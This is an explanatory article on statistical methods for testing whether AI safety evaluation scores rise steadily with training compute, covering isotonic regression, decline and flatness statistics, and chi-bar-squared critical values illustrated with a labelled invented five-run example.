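# Testing whether safety scores rise steadily with training compute

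## What does it mean for a safety score to rise with training compute?

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. Researchers use it to measure the scale of a training effort because it reflects both the size of the model and the amount of data it learned from. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in all. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, one of the largest known training efforts, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOPs.

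More training compute generally makes models more capable, but whether it also makes them safer is less settled. In the earlier work collected in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), some safety properties worsen with scale, some improve, and many are flat or mixed.

To study this question, researchers need a series of models that differ in compute and little else. A scaling run is one model in such a series, trained at a chosen level of compute. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) trained 255 models for *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, with compute budgets from 10^18 to 10^20 FLOPs. They set the training options by formula so that compute, model size and data size would explain most of the differences in performance. A safety score is a model's result on a safety evaluation, such as the percentage of harmful requests it refuses. Higher scores always mean safer behaviour here, so a percentage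 of harmful behaviour is first subtracted from 100, and 6% unsafe answers becomes a score of 94.

How safety scores change with compute matters in practice because it determines what a developer can infer about the next model from the last one. Suppose a developer has tested a model, found its score acceptable, and is now training a successor with ten times the compute. The old score is a minimum for the new one if safety never falls as compute rises. But if safety only tends to rise, the successor could score lower, and the developer would have to test it to find out.

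Regulation raises the same issue. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOPs. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the Act, commits developers to light evaluations at "trigger points" during a model's life, which they may define by training compute. It also lets them skip parts of earlier assessments that still apply. How far apart the trigger points can safely sit depends partly on whether safety can dip between them. (A rising safety score would not by itself earn the chapter's lighter treatment of "similarly safe or safer" models. Those must also score no higher than an older reference model on capability benchmarks, give or take a small margin, and extra compute tends to push those scores up.)

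### Three claims about one series

In a hypothetical example, a developer trains five models, each with ten times the compute of the one before, and tests them all on a safety evaluation of about 400 questions.

| Run | Compute relative to run 1 | Observed safety score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69 | 2 |
| 2 | 10 | 76 | 2 |
| 3 | 100 | 73 | 2 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 81 | 2 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 84 | 2 |

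*Invented data.*

The standard error is the typical size of the gap between the score a model got and the score it would have got with an unlimited supply of similar questions. For questions with a right and a wrong answer, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives it as √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share correct and n is the number of questions. A model that gets 80% of 400 questions right has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/400) = 0.02, or 2 points. Using 2 points for every model keeps the arithmetic simple, though the exact figure falls from 2.3 for the first model to 1.8 for the last.

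The claim that safety rises with compute can mean three things. It can mean that the model trained with the most compute is safer than the one trained with the least, which looks right, since the last run scores 15 points higher than the first. It can mean that safety rises on average, which also looks right, since the best-fitting straight line gains 3.5 points with every tenfold increase in compute. Or it can mean that safety never falls from one run to the next, though it may stay flat. Statisticians call such a sequence monotone. The observed scores break this third claim once, when they fall from 76 to 73. That fall could be real, or it could have happened because the third model was given an unlucky set of questions.

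If scores are monotone and not all equal, the last score is higher than the first and the fitted line slopes up. Those two claims don't imply that the scores are monotone, and neither implies the other. For example, true scores of 70, 90, 80, 60 and 71 end one point higher than they began, but the fitted line slopes down. With true scores of 70, 60, 70, 80 and 69, the line slopes up, but the last score is one point lower than the first.

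Finance researchers have long treated a difference between the top and bottom categories as evidence of a steady rise. To check whether returns rise with some characteristic of a stock or bond, they usually compared only those two categories. Romano and Wolf (2013), in *Testing for monotonicity in expected asset returns*, give a counterexample of five ordered categories with expected returns of 1.0, 1.5, 1.1, 1.4 and 1.6. The top category has a higher expected return than the bottom one, but the third has a much lower return than the second. Patton and Timmermann (2010), in *Monotonicity in asset returns*, found the same problem in real data. From 1964 to 2001, US Treasury bills with eleven months to run paid significantly more than bills with two, but the premium dropped between nine and ten months, and none of the monotonicity tests they tried supported a steady rise.

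Safety research can use language just as loosely. *SSP-Bench* (2026) describes the share of unsafe answers from Google's Gemma-3 models as "largely monotonic", although as the models get bigger it rises from 6.2% to 8.6% and 15.6%, then falls to 14.5%.

### True scores and noise

Asking whether a fall is real means separating the score a model got from its true score, the one it would get without measurement noise. The standard set-up, which Wei, Wainwright and Guntuboyina (2018), in *The geometry of hypothesis testing over convex cones*, apply to drug doses among other things, treats each observation as a true value plus normal noise. For K runs in order of compute,

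Y_k = θ_k + s_k ε_k,  k = 1, 2, …, K.

Here Y_k is the observed score of run k, θ_k is its true score, s_k is its standard error, and ε_k is an independent draw from the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. (Wei and colleagues use a single noise level for all observations; this version lets it differ by run.) In the example K is 5, Y_2 is 76, and every s_k is 2. The three claims are then statements about the θs, which nobody observes:

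- The top is safer than the bottom: θ_K > θ_1.
- Safety rises on average: the straight line that best fits the θs, plotted against the logarithm of compute, has a positive slope.
- Safety never falls: θ_1 ≤ θ_2 ≤ … ≤ θ_K.

Only the second uses the amount of compute each run had. The third needs only the order of the runs, so methods from dose-response studies apply easily. A pharmacologist who expects a higher dose to have at least as much effect as a lower one is making the same claim about a different θ.

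If the standard error s_k reflects only the choice of questions, as in the example, then θ_k is the true score of one particular trained model. Someone interested in compute in general, rather than in these five models, would want θ_k to be the average over repeated training runs at each compute level, and s_k would then also have to include the variation between runs. The normal distribution is a reasonable approximation for an average over hundreds of questions. Independence is a stronger assumption, and it can fail when all the models answer the same questions.

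Under this model, the difference between the second and third runs' observed scores has a standard error of √(s_2² + s_3²), or about 2.8 points, so the 3-point fall is only slightly larger than one standard error. If the two true scores were equal, noise alone would produce a fall at least that big about 14% of the time.

That 14% makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the step was singled out only after the scores were known. If all five true scores were equal, the chance that at least one of the four steps would show a fall of 3 points or more would be above one in four. A fair test has to consider all five scores together.

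### The vocabulary of testing

A hypothesis test starts from a null hypothesis, a default statement about the true scores that the analyst rejects only if the data fit it badly. One possible null is that all five true scores are equal, and rejecting it means adopting the alternative that safety rises. Another is that the true scores never fall, in which case the alternative is that they fall somewhere.

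The false-rejection rate is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when it is true. Analysts choose it in advance, most often at 5%. *Null Hypothesis Significance Testing I* (Orloff and Bloom, 2022), a set of MIT course notes, illustrates it with ten tosses of a coin and the null hypothesis that the coin is fair. An analyst who rejects this hypothesis after two or fewer heads, or eight or more, will wrongly reject it for 11% of fair coins.

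The critical value is the threshold that the test statistic, a single number computed from the data, must pass before the analyst rejects the null hypothesis. The chosen false-rejection rate determines this threshold. To keep that rate under 5%, the coin tosser must reject only after seeing at most one head or at least nine, which lowers the rate to about 2%.

Power is the probability of rejecting the null when it is false. It depends on how far the truth is from the null. With the looser thresholds of two and eight, the test rejects the null in only 18% of attempts if the coin lands heads 60% of the time, and in 38% if it lands heads 70% of the time. Collecting more data usually increases power.

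When power is that low, failing to reject the null is only weak evidence for it, so Orloff and Bloom write "do not reject" where a beginner might write "accept". Likewise, if an analyst takes "safety never falls" as the null and fails to reject it, the score may never fall, or the analyst may have asked too few questions to detect a fall. Patton and Timmermann consider this a drawback of making the favoured theory the null, since scarce or noisy data then make the theory look confirmed.

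### Why a trend line or a rank correlation is not enough

A simpler test is to fit a line and check that it slopes upward. In the example, the fitted slope is 3.5 points per tenfold increase in training compute, with a standard error of 0.63. That puts the slope about five and a half standard errors above zero, which is very strong evidence that the safety score rises on average.

The positive slope is not evidence about the individual steps, because a straight line with a positive slope rises at every step, whatever the data did. The fitted scores are 69.6, 73.1, 76.6, 80.1 and 83.6. Between the second and third runs, the observed score fell by 3 points, but the fitted score rose by 3.5. Romano and Wolf explain that if the analyst can take it for granted that the true relation is linear, a positive slope does establish a steady rise, and more efficiently than step-by-step comparisons would.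 If linearity is in doubt, the slope doesn't establish whether the rise is steady.

A larger evaluation would not make the fitted line evidence of a steady rise either. If the developer used 40,000 questions per model and got the same five scores, the standard errors would shrink to 0.2. The slope would then be 55 standard errors above zero, and the fall from 76 to 73 would be more than ten standard errors of the difference. The evidence would be overwhelming both that the score rises on average and that it sometimes falls.

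Hothorn (2023), in *Tests for strict monotonic trend in bio-medical dose-response relationships*, shows that common trend tests are significant whenever the response at the highest dose is far enough above the control group's, even if the response moves the other way at lower doses. He simulates such a case, and two standard tests both report an increasing trend with p < 0.0001, meaning that data at least this extreme would occur less than once in 10,000 tries if dose had no effect. He also revisits a study of alcohol and breast cancer. An earlier analysis had fitted a log-linear model and concluded that each extra gram of alcohol a day was associated with a 4.6% higher risk, but in the underlying data, only the highest intake group supports an increase.

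It is still sensible to report slopes. Held and colleagues report their results on risky behaviour this way, in percentage points per tenfold increase in compute. A slope shows the average direction, but not whether any single increase in compute made the behaviour worse.

A rank correlation seems better suited because it assumes no particular shape, but it can be high even when scores sometimes fall. Spearman's version compares the order of the scores with the order of compute and runs from −1 for complete reversal to 1 for perfect agreement. In the example, two neighbouring runs have swapped places, so each is one rank out and the formula gives 1 − 6 × 2/(5 × 24) = 0.9. Only five of the 120 possible orderings of five scores give a correlation of at least 0.9, so the result would pass a one-sided test at the 5% level. But the null hypothesis in that test is that the scores are unrelated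 to compute, so rejecting it does not rule out a series that mostly rises and sometimes falls.

The coefficient also doesn't depend on the size of the fall. If the second run had scored 80 and the third 70, the ranks would be the same and the correlation would still be 0.9, even though the fall would be 10 points, or three and a half standard errors. It doesn't account for noise either, and would be 0.9 whether the test had 400 questions or 40,000. In a longer series, a single reversal barely lowers the correlation. With 20 runs, swapping the ranks of two neighbours leaves it above 0.998.

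Testing the third claim requires a statistic that is zero when the scores never fall and grows with the depth of a fall relative to the noise. The distance from the observed scores to the nearest never-falling series has both properties.

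## How does a cone-projection test measure departure from a rising sequence?

A cone-projection test treats a series of scores as a single point. Five scores, for example, are the coordinates of a point in five-dimensional space, just as two numbers locate a place on a map. Every possible series of true scores is also a point in this space, and the series that never fall form a region. The test measures how far the observed point lies from that region.

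### The region of never-falling sequences

With K runs, the region contains every sequence that satisfies K − 1 inequalities, one for each step:

θ_2 − θ_1 ≥ 0,  θ_3 − θ_2 ≥ 0,  …,  θ_K − θ_{K−1} ≥ 0.

The region is a convex cone, meaning that it contains every sum and every non-negative multiple of its members. If two sequences never fall, their sum never falls either, and neither does a sequence with every value doubled. Multiplying by −1 is different, because it turns each rise into a fall. Only the flat sequences, in which all values are equal, stay in the region when their signs change. (A score of −80% is meaningless, but the geometry ignores the limits at 0 and 100.)

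Suppose there are three runs, all with the same standard error. In three-dimensional space, the sequences with θ_1 = θ_2 form one plane and those with θ_2 = θ_3 form another. The planes cross along the line of flat sequences. The cone of never-falling sequences is a wedge between the planes, like the space between the covers of a half-open book whose spine is that line.

Seen from the end of the spine, the wedge spans 60 degrees, a sixth of the circle, because three different scores can come in six orders and only one of them rises throughout. If the observed point is outside the wedge, the nearest point in the wedge is on a cover or on the spine. Scores of 69, 76 and 73 are closest to the cover where the last two values are equal, while scores of 76, 73 and 69 are closest to the spine, where all three are equal.

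### The nearest never-falling sequence

The test measures distance in units of noise. The squared distance between the observed scores Y and a candidate sequence θ is

d²(Y, θ) = Σ (Y_k − θ_k)² / s_k²,

where the sum runs over all K runs. A gap of 2 points adds 1 to the total if the run's standard error is 2 points, and adds 4 if the standard error is 1 point.

The projection of Y onto a cone is the member of the cone closest to Y. A closed convex cone has exactly one such member. When the cone is the set of never-falling sequences, statisticians call the projection the isotonic fit. In the running example, the observed scores are 69, 76, 73, 81 and 84, and the isotonic fit f is 69, 74.5, 74.5, 81 and 84.

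Sen and Meyer (2013), in *Testing against a linear regression model using ideas from shape-restricted estimation*, give two conditions that identify a projection f. The remainder, Y − f, must be perpendicular to f and must not make an acute angle with any member of the cone. Two sequences x and y are perpendicular here if Σ x_k y_k / s_k² is zero, and the angle between them is acute if that sum is positive.

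In the example, the remainder is (0, 1.5, −1.5, 0, 0). Multiplying it by the fit gives 1.5 × 74.5 − 1.5 × 74.5 = 0, so the two are perpendicular. Multiplying it by any never-falling sequence θ gives 1.5 × (θ_2 − θ_3), which can't be positive because θ_2 is at most θ_3. The common divisor of 4 doesn't affect either sign. Both conditions hold, so no never-falling sequence is closer to the data than the fit.

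The polar cone is the set of all vectors that make an angle of at least 90 degrees with every member of the original cone. *Ordered Risk Minimization* (2023) gives a short proof that, for the cone of never-falling sequences, the running total of a polar vector's entries from left to right never drops below zero and ends at zero. When standard errors differ, this applies to the entries divided by s_k². The remainder in the example has running totals of 0, 1.5, 0, 0 and 0. Any amount by which the scores exceed the fit comes before the shortfall that cancels it, so a polar vector describes a pure decline.

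By Moreau's theorem, which Wei and colleagues use throughout their analysis, any vector is the sum of two perpendicular parts: its projection onto a closed convex cone and its projection onto the polar cone. Applied to safety scores, the theorem splits a series into a part that never falls and a part that contains only decline. If the observed scores never fall, the second part is zero.

### Finding the fit by pooling

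For independent errors, the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm finds the isotonic fit by taking a few averages. *Isotone Optimization in R* (De Leeuw, Hornik and Mair, 2009) bases the algorithm on the fact that when two neighbouring scores are out of order, their fitted values must be equal. If the fitted values rose from the first to the second, the analyst could move at least one towards the other, and closer to its observed score, without putting the fitted values out of order.

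The algorithm has four steps:

1. Treat each run as a block. Its value is the observed score, and its weight is w_k = 1/s_k².
2. Find two neighbouring blocks in which the earlier one has the higher value.
3. Merge them. The new value is the weighted average of the two old ones, and the new weight is their sum.
4. Repeat until no block is higher than the one after it, then give every run the value of its block.

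In the running example, only runs 2 and 3 are out of order. Their standard errors are equal, so the merged value is the plain average of 76 and 73, or 74.5. This is higher than 69 and lower than 81, so the algorithm stops.

A harder case shows why step 4 is necessary. Suppose run 4 had scored 72 instead of 81, and run 3 had answered 1,600 questions instead of 400, which would halve run 3's standard error to about 1 point. Run 3 would then have a weight of 1, and the other runs would each have a weight of 0.25.

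- Runs 2 and 3 are out of order. Merging them gives (0.25 × 76 + 1 × 73)/1.25 = 73.6, with a weight of 1.25. The merged value is closer to 73 because run 3 has the more precise score.
- The new block is higher than run 4, so they have to merge too. Their average is (1.25 × 73.6 + 0.25 × 72)/1.5 = 73.3, with a weight of 1.5.
- That lies between 69 and 84, so the fit is 69, 73.3, 73.3, 73.3 and 84.

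The order of the merges doesn't affect the answer, and K runs never need more than K − 1 merges.

### When the errors are correlated

If all the models answer the same questions, an unusually hard set lowers all their scores together. The analyst then needs the full covariance matrix V, which has the squared standard errors on its diagonal and the covariances between runs elsewhere. The squared distance becomes

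d²(Y, θ) = (Y − θ)ᵀ V⁻¹ (Y − θ).

When the errors are independent, V⁻¹ has the weights 1/s_k² on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so this is the same distance as before. When they are correlated, pooling generally gives the wrong answer, so finding the fit means solving a quadratic programme, that is, minimising a quadratic function subject to linear inequalities. Standard software does this almost instantly for a handful of runs. For example, Liao and Meyer's *coneproj* includes a routine that converts a quadratic programme into a cone projection.

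Suppose the errors of neighbouring runs in the running example have a correlation of 0.5, which halves with each further step. The fit is then 68.25, 74.5, 74.5, 81.75 and 84.375, so all five values differ from the observed scores, although only one pair was out of order. The fitted value for run 3 is 1.5 points above its observed score. Because the errors are correlated, if run 3 scored too low by chance, runs 4 and 5 probably did too, so their fitted values also go up.

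When two runs share part of their error, that part cancels in the difference between them. The difference between runs 2 and 3 then has a standard error of 2 points instead of 2.8, which makes a 3-point fall harder to attribute to noise. The squared distance doubles as a result, from 1.125 to 2.25.

Grömping's *Inference with Linear Equality and Inequality Constraints Using R* analyzes the grades of 2,397 first-year university students in Iowa, grouped by their high school rank. The model estimates how far each group is above the lowest-ranked one, adjusting for entrance exam scores. Students in the 41–50% band were 0.15 grade points above the lowest group, and those in the 51–60% band were only 0.09 above it. When Grömping required grades never to fall with rank, both figures became 0.19, which is higher than either original, whereas a weighted average of the two would lie between them.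 The figures rose because the lowest group had done better than the one above it, so the fit had to narrow that gap, which increased every other group's lead over the lowest one.

The choice of distance matters because different distances can produce different fitted scores from the same observed scores. Freyberger and Kappenberg (2026), in *Minimax Choice of Projection Geometry under Linear Inequality Constraints*, explain that maximum likelihood in standard models leads to a distance based on the inverse covariance matrix. With this distance, the fitted scores are on average at least as accurate as the observed ones if at most two inequalities are close to binding. With more, that guarantee can fail, and they construct a case with three inequalities in which a different distance has a lower worst-case error. Their simulations of ordered treatments, which resemble a series of scaling runs,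 support using the inverse covariance matrix. But a developer with five runs has four inequalities, and so should be wary of presenting the fitted scores as better estimates than the observed ones.

Another, more basic reason not to report the isotonic fit alone is that it can never show a decline in safety. Sen (2025), in *Kernel-Based Nonparametric Tests for Shape Constraints*, points out that imposing a shape on an estimate can make it more precise, but the estimate then can't show whether the data support that shape.

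### The two statistics

The decline statistic is the squared distance from the observed scores to the isotonic fit:

D = Σ (Y_k − f_k)² / s_k².

The flatness statistic is the squared distance from the isotonic fit to the common mean m, the weighted average of all the scores:

F = Σ (f_k − m)² / s_k²,  where m = Σ w_k Y_k / Σ w_k.

In the running example, the weights are equal and m is 383/5 = 76.6.

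| Run | Observed score | Isotonic fit | Contribution to D | Contribution to F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69 | 69 | 0 | 14.44 |
| 2 | 76 | 74.5 | 0.5625 | 1.1025 |
| 3 | 73 | 74.5 | 0.5625 | 1.1025 |
| 4 | 81 | 81 | 0 | 4.84 |
| 5 | 84 | 84 | 0 | 13.69 |
| Total | | | 1.125 | 35.175 |

Both statistics are likelihood ratios. The likelihood L(θ) of a set of true scores θ is the probability density of the observed scores Y if θ were true. Under the normal model, −2 log L(θ) equals d²(Y, θ) plus a constant, so the member of any region with the highest likelihood is the one nearest to the data.

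A likelihood ratio test compares the best explanation the null hypothesis allows with the best one in a larger region that also includes the alternative. Wei and colleagues define the statistic as −2 log of the ratio between the two likelihoods. The constants cancel, leaving

T = d²(Y, null region) − d²(Y, larger region).

For the decline test, the null region is the cone of never-falling sequences, and the larger region is the whole space, which contains the observed scores. The second distance is therefore zero, and T = D. Al Mohamad, Goeman and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Critical Value for Constrained Likelihood Ratio Testing*, note that D is also the squared length of the projection onto the polar cone, so D measures the size of the purely declining part of the scores.

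For the flatness test, the null region is the line of flat sequences, and the larger region is the cone. The nearest flat sequence has m in every place, so T = d²(Y, m) − D. The remainder can't make an acute angle with any sequence in the cone, and the cone contains every flat sequence and its negative, so the remainder is perpendicular to every flat sequence. It is also perpendicular to the fit, and therefore to the difference between the fit and the nearest flat sequence. Pythagoras' theorem then gives d²(Y, m) = D + F, so T = F. In the example, the squared distance from the scores to the common mean is 1.125 + 35.175 = 36.3.

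This derivation assumes known standard errors. If the runs share an unknown noise level, Sen and Meyer use the ratio F/(D + F), in which the noise level cancels. The ratio is about 0.97 in the example.

### Reading the numbers

When only one pair of neighbouring scores is out of order and the errors are independent, D is the squared fall divided by the squared standard error of the fall. For a fall from 76 to 73, which is 3 points, and a squared standard error of 8, D is 9/8 = 1.125. With 100 times as many questions and the same scores, D would be 112.5.

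When scores fall several times in a row, D grows much faster than the number of falls. If the five scores were 82, 79, 76, 73 and 70, each step would be a 3-point fall, only slightly more than one standard error. But the algorithm would pool all five runs at 76, and D would be 22.5, which is 20 times its value for a single 3-point fall. Comparing neighbouring scores one pair at a time could miss this gradual decline.

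The flatness statistic is related to the trend line. *Bartholomew's tests for ordered alternatives*, an online reference page, defines a version of the test using contrasts, which are weighted sums of the scores whose coefficients sum to zero. The analyst considers every contrast whose coefficients never fall, divides each by its standard error, and takes the largest result. With known and equal standard errors, that maximum is the square root of F, or 5.93 in the example. The slope of the fitted line is one of these contrasts, with coefficients of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and it was 5.53 standard errors above zero. F can therefore detect a rise that comes in one jump, or levels off early, better than the slope can.

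But F is no better than the slope at detecting a fall along the way. If run 2 had scored 80 and run 3 had scored 70, the fit would be 69, 75, 75, 81 and 84. F would hardly change, from 35.2 to 34.2, while D would jump from 1.1 to 12.5. F changes so little because the analyst computes it from the isotonic fit, which smooths out the fall. A large F is therefore evidence that the scores are not all equal, assuming they never fall, and only D measures whether that assumption is plausible.

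Grömping ran both tests on the Iowa grades with a model that treated the four lowest-ranked groups as equal. The test for flatness gave a statistic of 215 (p < 0.0001), and the test for decline gave 3.36 (p = 0.79). The grades clearly rose with high-school rank, and noise could easily explain the reversals. Converting these statistics to p-values requires critical values that depend on the shape of the cone.

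### Where the method came from

Several researchers independently developed isotonic regression in the 1950s. De Leeuw and colleagues write that when Constance van Eeden defended her dissertation on ordered parameters in Amsterdam in June 1958, her supervisor remarked that an American professor had just beaten her to it. The professor was Hugh Brunk, who had published on the problem in 1955, both alone and with four co-authors.

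The statistician David Bartholomew turned the idea into a test in a series of papers from 1959 to 1961. His null hypothesis was that several means are equal, and his alternative was that they follow a known order. The F test in analysis of variance, the usual way to compare means, tests for differences of any kind. Chacko (1963) explains in *Testing Homogeneity Against Ordered Alternatives* that a test for ordered means should concentrate its power on the ordered patterns. Chacko extended Bartholomew's work and found explicit formulas for groups of equal size. In the same year, Akio Kudo published a one-sided test for several means with correlated errors, where the alternative is that none of the means is negative.

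These tests all took equal means as the null hypothesis. Robertson and Wegman (1978), in *Likelihood Ratio Tests for Order Restrictions in Exponential Families*, instead used the order as the null, as the decline test does. They also proved that adding a member of a convex cone to any point never moves that point further from the cone. Adding a steady rise to a set of scores therefore never increases D, and a false rejection is most likely when the means are equal.

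Three books became the standard references. *Statistical Inference under Order Restrictions* (1972), by Barlow, Bartholomew, Bremner and Brunk, collected the early results. Robertson, Wright and Dykstra covered the next 16 years in *Order Restricted Statistical Inference* (1988). Silvapulle and Sen's *Constrained Statistical Inference* (2004) is the source of the labels "type A" for problems like the flatness test and "type B" for problems like the decline test.

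*Properties of Likelihood Inference for Order Restricted Models* argues that likelihood methods for ordered data behave unintuitively under many kinds of restriction, such as a "tree" order, in which several groups are compared with one control but not with each other. Perlman and Wu (2002) answer criticisms of this kind in *A defense of the likelihood ratio test for one-sided and order-restricted alternatives*. The dispute matters less for scaling runs, because they form a single chain from the least compute to the most, and the first paper finds likelihood methods satisfactory for a simple order like that.

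## How are critical values found that hold with only a few runs?

In the running example, the decline statistic D is 1.125 and the flatness statistic F is 35.175. To decide whether either value justifies rejection, the analyst needs a nonasymptotic critical value, a threshold that keeps the false-rejection rate at 5% even with five runs, rather than only in the large-sample limit.

### Why the usual tables fail

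The sum of the squares of d independent standard normal variables has a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom. Its 95th percentile is 3.84 for one degree of freedom, 5.99 for two, 7.81 for three and 9.49 for four. When a null hypothesis consists of equations, the likelihood ratio statistic typically has this distribution, with one degree of freedom for each equation. The hypothesis that five true scores are all equal consists of four equations, so an analyst testing for any difference among them would use 9.49.

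The hypothesis that the true scores never fall consists of four inequalities instead. An inequality adds to D only if it binds, meaning that the fit has to set two neighbouring values equal to satisfy it. In the running example, only the inequality between runs 2 and 3 binds. With different noise, anywhere from zero to four could bind, so no single row of the table gives the right critical value. If all five true scores were equal, with independent and equally large errors, always comparing D with 9.49 would wrongly reject the hypothesis 2.2% of the time, and always using 3.84 would do so 25% of the time.

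### The least favourable case

Many different sequences of true scores never fall, and the false-rejection rate differs among them. The threshold has to work for the least favourable case, the one in which false rejection is most likely. Robertson and Wegman proved that, for the decline test, this is the case in which all the true scores are equal.

The observed scores are Y = θ + N, where θ is the true scores and N is the noise. P is the projection of N onto the cone.

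1. If the null hypothesis is true, θ is in the cone. P is in it too, and so is their sum, θ + P.
2. D is the squared distance from Y to the nearest member of the cone, so it can't exceed the squared distance from Y to θ + P.
3. Y − (θ + P) equals N − P, so that second distance is just the distance from the noise to the cone.

Therefore D(θ + N) ≤ D(N) for every possible draw of the noise. A real rise can hide a decline that noise would have produced, but can't create one. D(N) is the value D would take if all the true scores were equal, whether at zero or at 80, because adding a constant to every score moves the fit by the same amount. So if D exceeds a threshold 5% of the time when the true scores are equal, it exceeds that threshold at most 5% of the time for any true scores that never fall. The argument requires the noise to have the same distribution whatever the true scores are, but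 the errors don't have to be normal or independent.

The drawback is that the test can be very cautious. If runs 2 and 3 have equal true scores and the true scores rise steeply at every other step, noise can produce a fall only between those two runs. The five-run threshold derived below then gives a false-rejection rate of about 0.3%, far below the permitted 5%.

The flatness test has no such problem. Its null hypothesis contains only flat sequences, and F has the same distribution for all of them.

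### A mixture of chi-squared distributions

With three runs, the critical values follow from angles around the line where all three scores are equal. The cone of scores that never fall is a wedge that takes up 60 of the 360 degrees around this line. The polar cone takes up 120 degrees on the opposite side, and the two gaps between the cones are right angles. When the true scores are equal and the errors are independent and equally large, noise is equally likely to point in any direction, so each region's probability is its share of the 360 degrees. The observed scores therefore never fall with probability 1/6 (the wedge), the fit pools two runs with probability 1/2 (the two right angles), and it pools all three with probability 1/3 (the polar cone).

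The same reasoning works for any number of runs. Suppose the fit has ℓ distinct values, so that pooling has left ℓ blocks. Measured in standard errors, the noise then splits into two perpendicular parts:

- deviations of runs from their block's average, which have K − ℓ dimensions and a squared length of D
- deviations of block averages from the overall average, which have ℓ − 1 dimensions and a squared length of F.

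Pooling leaves these particular blocks if the running total of deviations within each block never drops below zero and the block averages rise from left to right. Doubling all the noise would not affect whether these conditions hold, so they restrict the direction of each part but not its length. The length of a standard normal vector is independent of its direction. So, given the blocks, D still has a chi-squared distribution with K − ℓ degrees of freedom, and F has one with ℓ − 1.

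If p_ℓ is the probability that the fit has ℓ distinct values, averaging over ℓ gives

P(D > c) = Σ p_ℓ P(χ²_{K−ℓ} > c),

P(F > c) = Σ p_ℓ P(χ²_{ℓ−1} > c),

where ℓ runs from 1 to K and a chi-squared variable with zero degrees of freedom is always zero. Statisticians call such a mixture a chi-bar-squared distribution. Dardanoni and Forcina (1998), in *A Unified Approach to Likelihood Inference on Stochastic Orderings*, give the general formula for any closed convex cone and any covariance matrix.

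### Counting the weights

When the errors are equal and independent, the weights can be found by counting. K different noise values can be arranged in K! equally likely orders, and the weight p_ℓ is the share of those orders for which the fit has ℓ distinct values.

Each order corresponds to one way of seating the K values around identical round tables. To go from the order to the seating, pool the values and seat each block at its own table, keeping the values in sequence. To go back, the analyst has to decide where to cut each circle and how to arrange the tables. The tables go in order of their averages, lowest first. For each circle, exactly one starting point gives a running total of deviations that never drops below zero, namely the seat just after the total reaches its lowest point. So the number of orders that give ℓ distinct values equals the number of ways to seat K people at ℓ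 round tables with none left empty. This is the unsigned Stirling number of the first kind, c(K, ℓ), and

p_ℓ = c(K, ℓ)/K!.

An extra person can either start a new table or sit to the right of any of the K−1 people already seated, so c(K, ℓ) = c(K−1, ℓ−1) + (K−1) c(K−1, ℓ). For three runs the numbers are 2, 3 and 1, and dividing them by 6 gives the same probabilities as the angles. For four runs the numbers are 6, 11, 6 and 1, and for five they are as follows.

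| Distinct values in the fit | Probability | Degrees of freedom for D | Degrees of freedom for F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24/120 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 50/120 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 35/120 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 10/120 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 1/120 | 0 | 4 |

The critical value is the number c that the mixture exceeds with probability 5%. For the decline test with three runs, c is 4.58. A chi-squared variable exceeds 4.58 with probability 0.0324 with one degree of freedom and 0.1013 with two. The mixture weights these cases by 1/2 and 1/3, which gives 0.0324/2 + 0.1013/3 = 0.050. Al Mohamad and colleagues report about 4.6 for the same case. The critical value for the flatness test is 3.82 with three runs. With five runs, the critical values are 5.05 for flatness and about 7.66 for decline. The decline value is higher because noise around equal true scores usually makes the fit pool several runs, which gives D more degrees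 of freedom than F.

In the running example, F is 35.175, far above its critical value of 5.05. If the true scores were all equal, an F at least this large would occur in about two of every 100 million series. D is 1.125, well below its critical value of 7.66, and noise alone would produce a D at least this large in 69% of series with equal true scores. Assuming the true scores never fall, the developer can conclude that they are not all equal, and D gives no evidence that they do fall.

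### Unequal or correlated errors

When the standard errors differ or the errors are correlated, the Stirling numbers no longer apply, because the cone has different angles once distance is measured in units of noise. With three runs, the weights still have a formula. The probability that noise alone gives a never-falling sequence is 1/4 + arcsin(r)/(2π), where r is the correlation between the errors of the two steps, Y_2 − Y_1 and Y_3 − Y_2. The fit pools exactly two runs with probability 1/2, whatever r is, and all three with the remaining probability.

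If the three scores have equal, independent errors, the correlation r between the two steps is −1/2, because the middle score enters the steps with opposite signs. If the errors are independent but their standard errors differ, r can be anywhere between −1 and 0. The decline threshold for three runs then lies between 4.23 and 5.14, so moderate differences in precision change it little.

Larger series require simulation. Dardanoni and Forcina describe calculating the weights as a difficult numerical problem in four or more dimensions, but say that simulation easily gives reasonably accurate estimates. For any known covariance matrix V, the recipe is:

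1. Draw K noise values from the normal distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix V.
2. Treat them as observed scores and compute D and F, using the same V to measure distance.
3. Repeat this 100,000 times.
4. Use the 95th percentile of the simulated values of each statistic as its critical value.

With that many draws, the simulated threshold's actual false-rejection rate should be within about 0.15 percentage points of 5%. To compute a p-value, the analyst counts the simulated values at least as large as the observed one, adds one, and divides by the number of draws plus one. Adding one to both counts keeps the false-rejection rate from exceeding 5% even with few draws.

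### Letting the data choose the degrees of freedom

The mixture averages over all the patterns of pooling that might have occurred, but the analyst knows which one did once the scores are measured. In the running example, the fit has four distinct values, so D has one degree of freedom given that pattern. The ordinary chi-squared table then gives a threshold of 3.84 instead of 7.66.

Wollan and Dykstra (1986) and Iverson and Harp (1987) independently proposed such a test for ordered means. They conjectured that its false-rejection rate never exceeds the stated level, but supported this only with simulations and an argument for very small noise. Al Mohamad and colleagues proved the conjecture for any sample size and any cone defined by finitely many linear inequalities.

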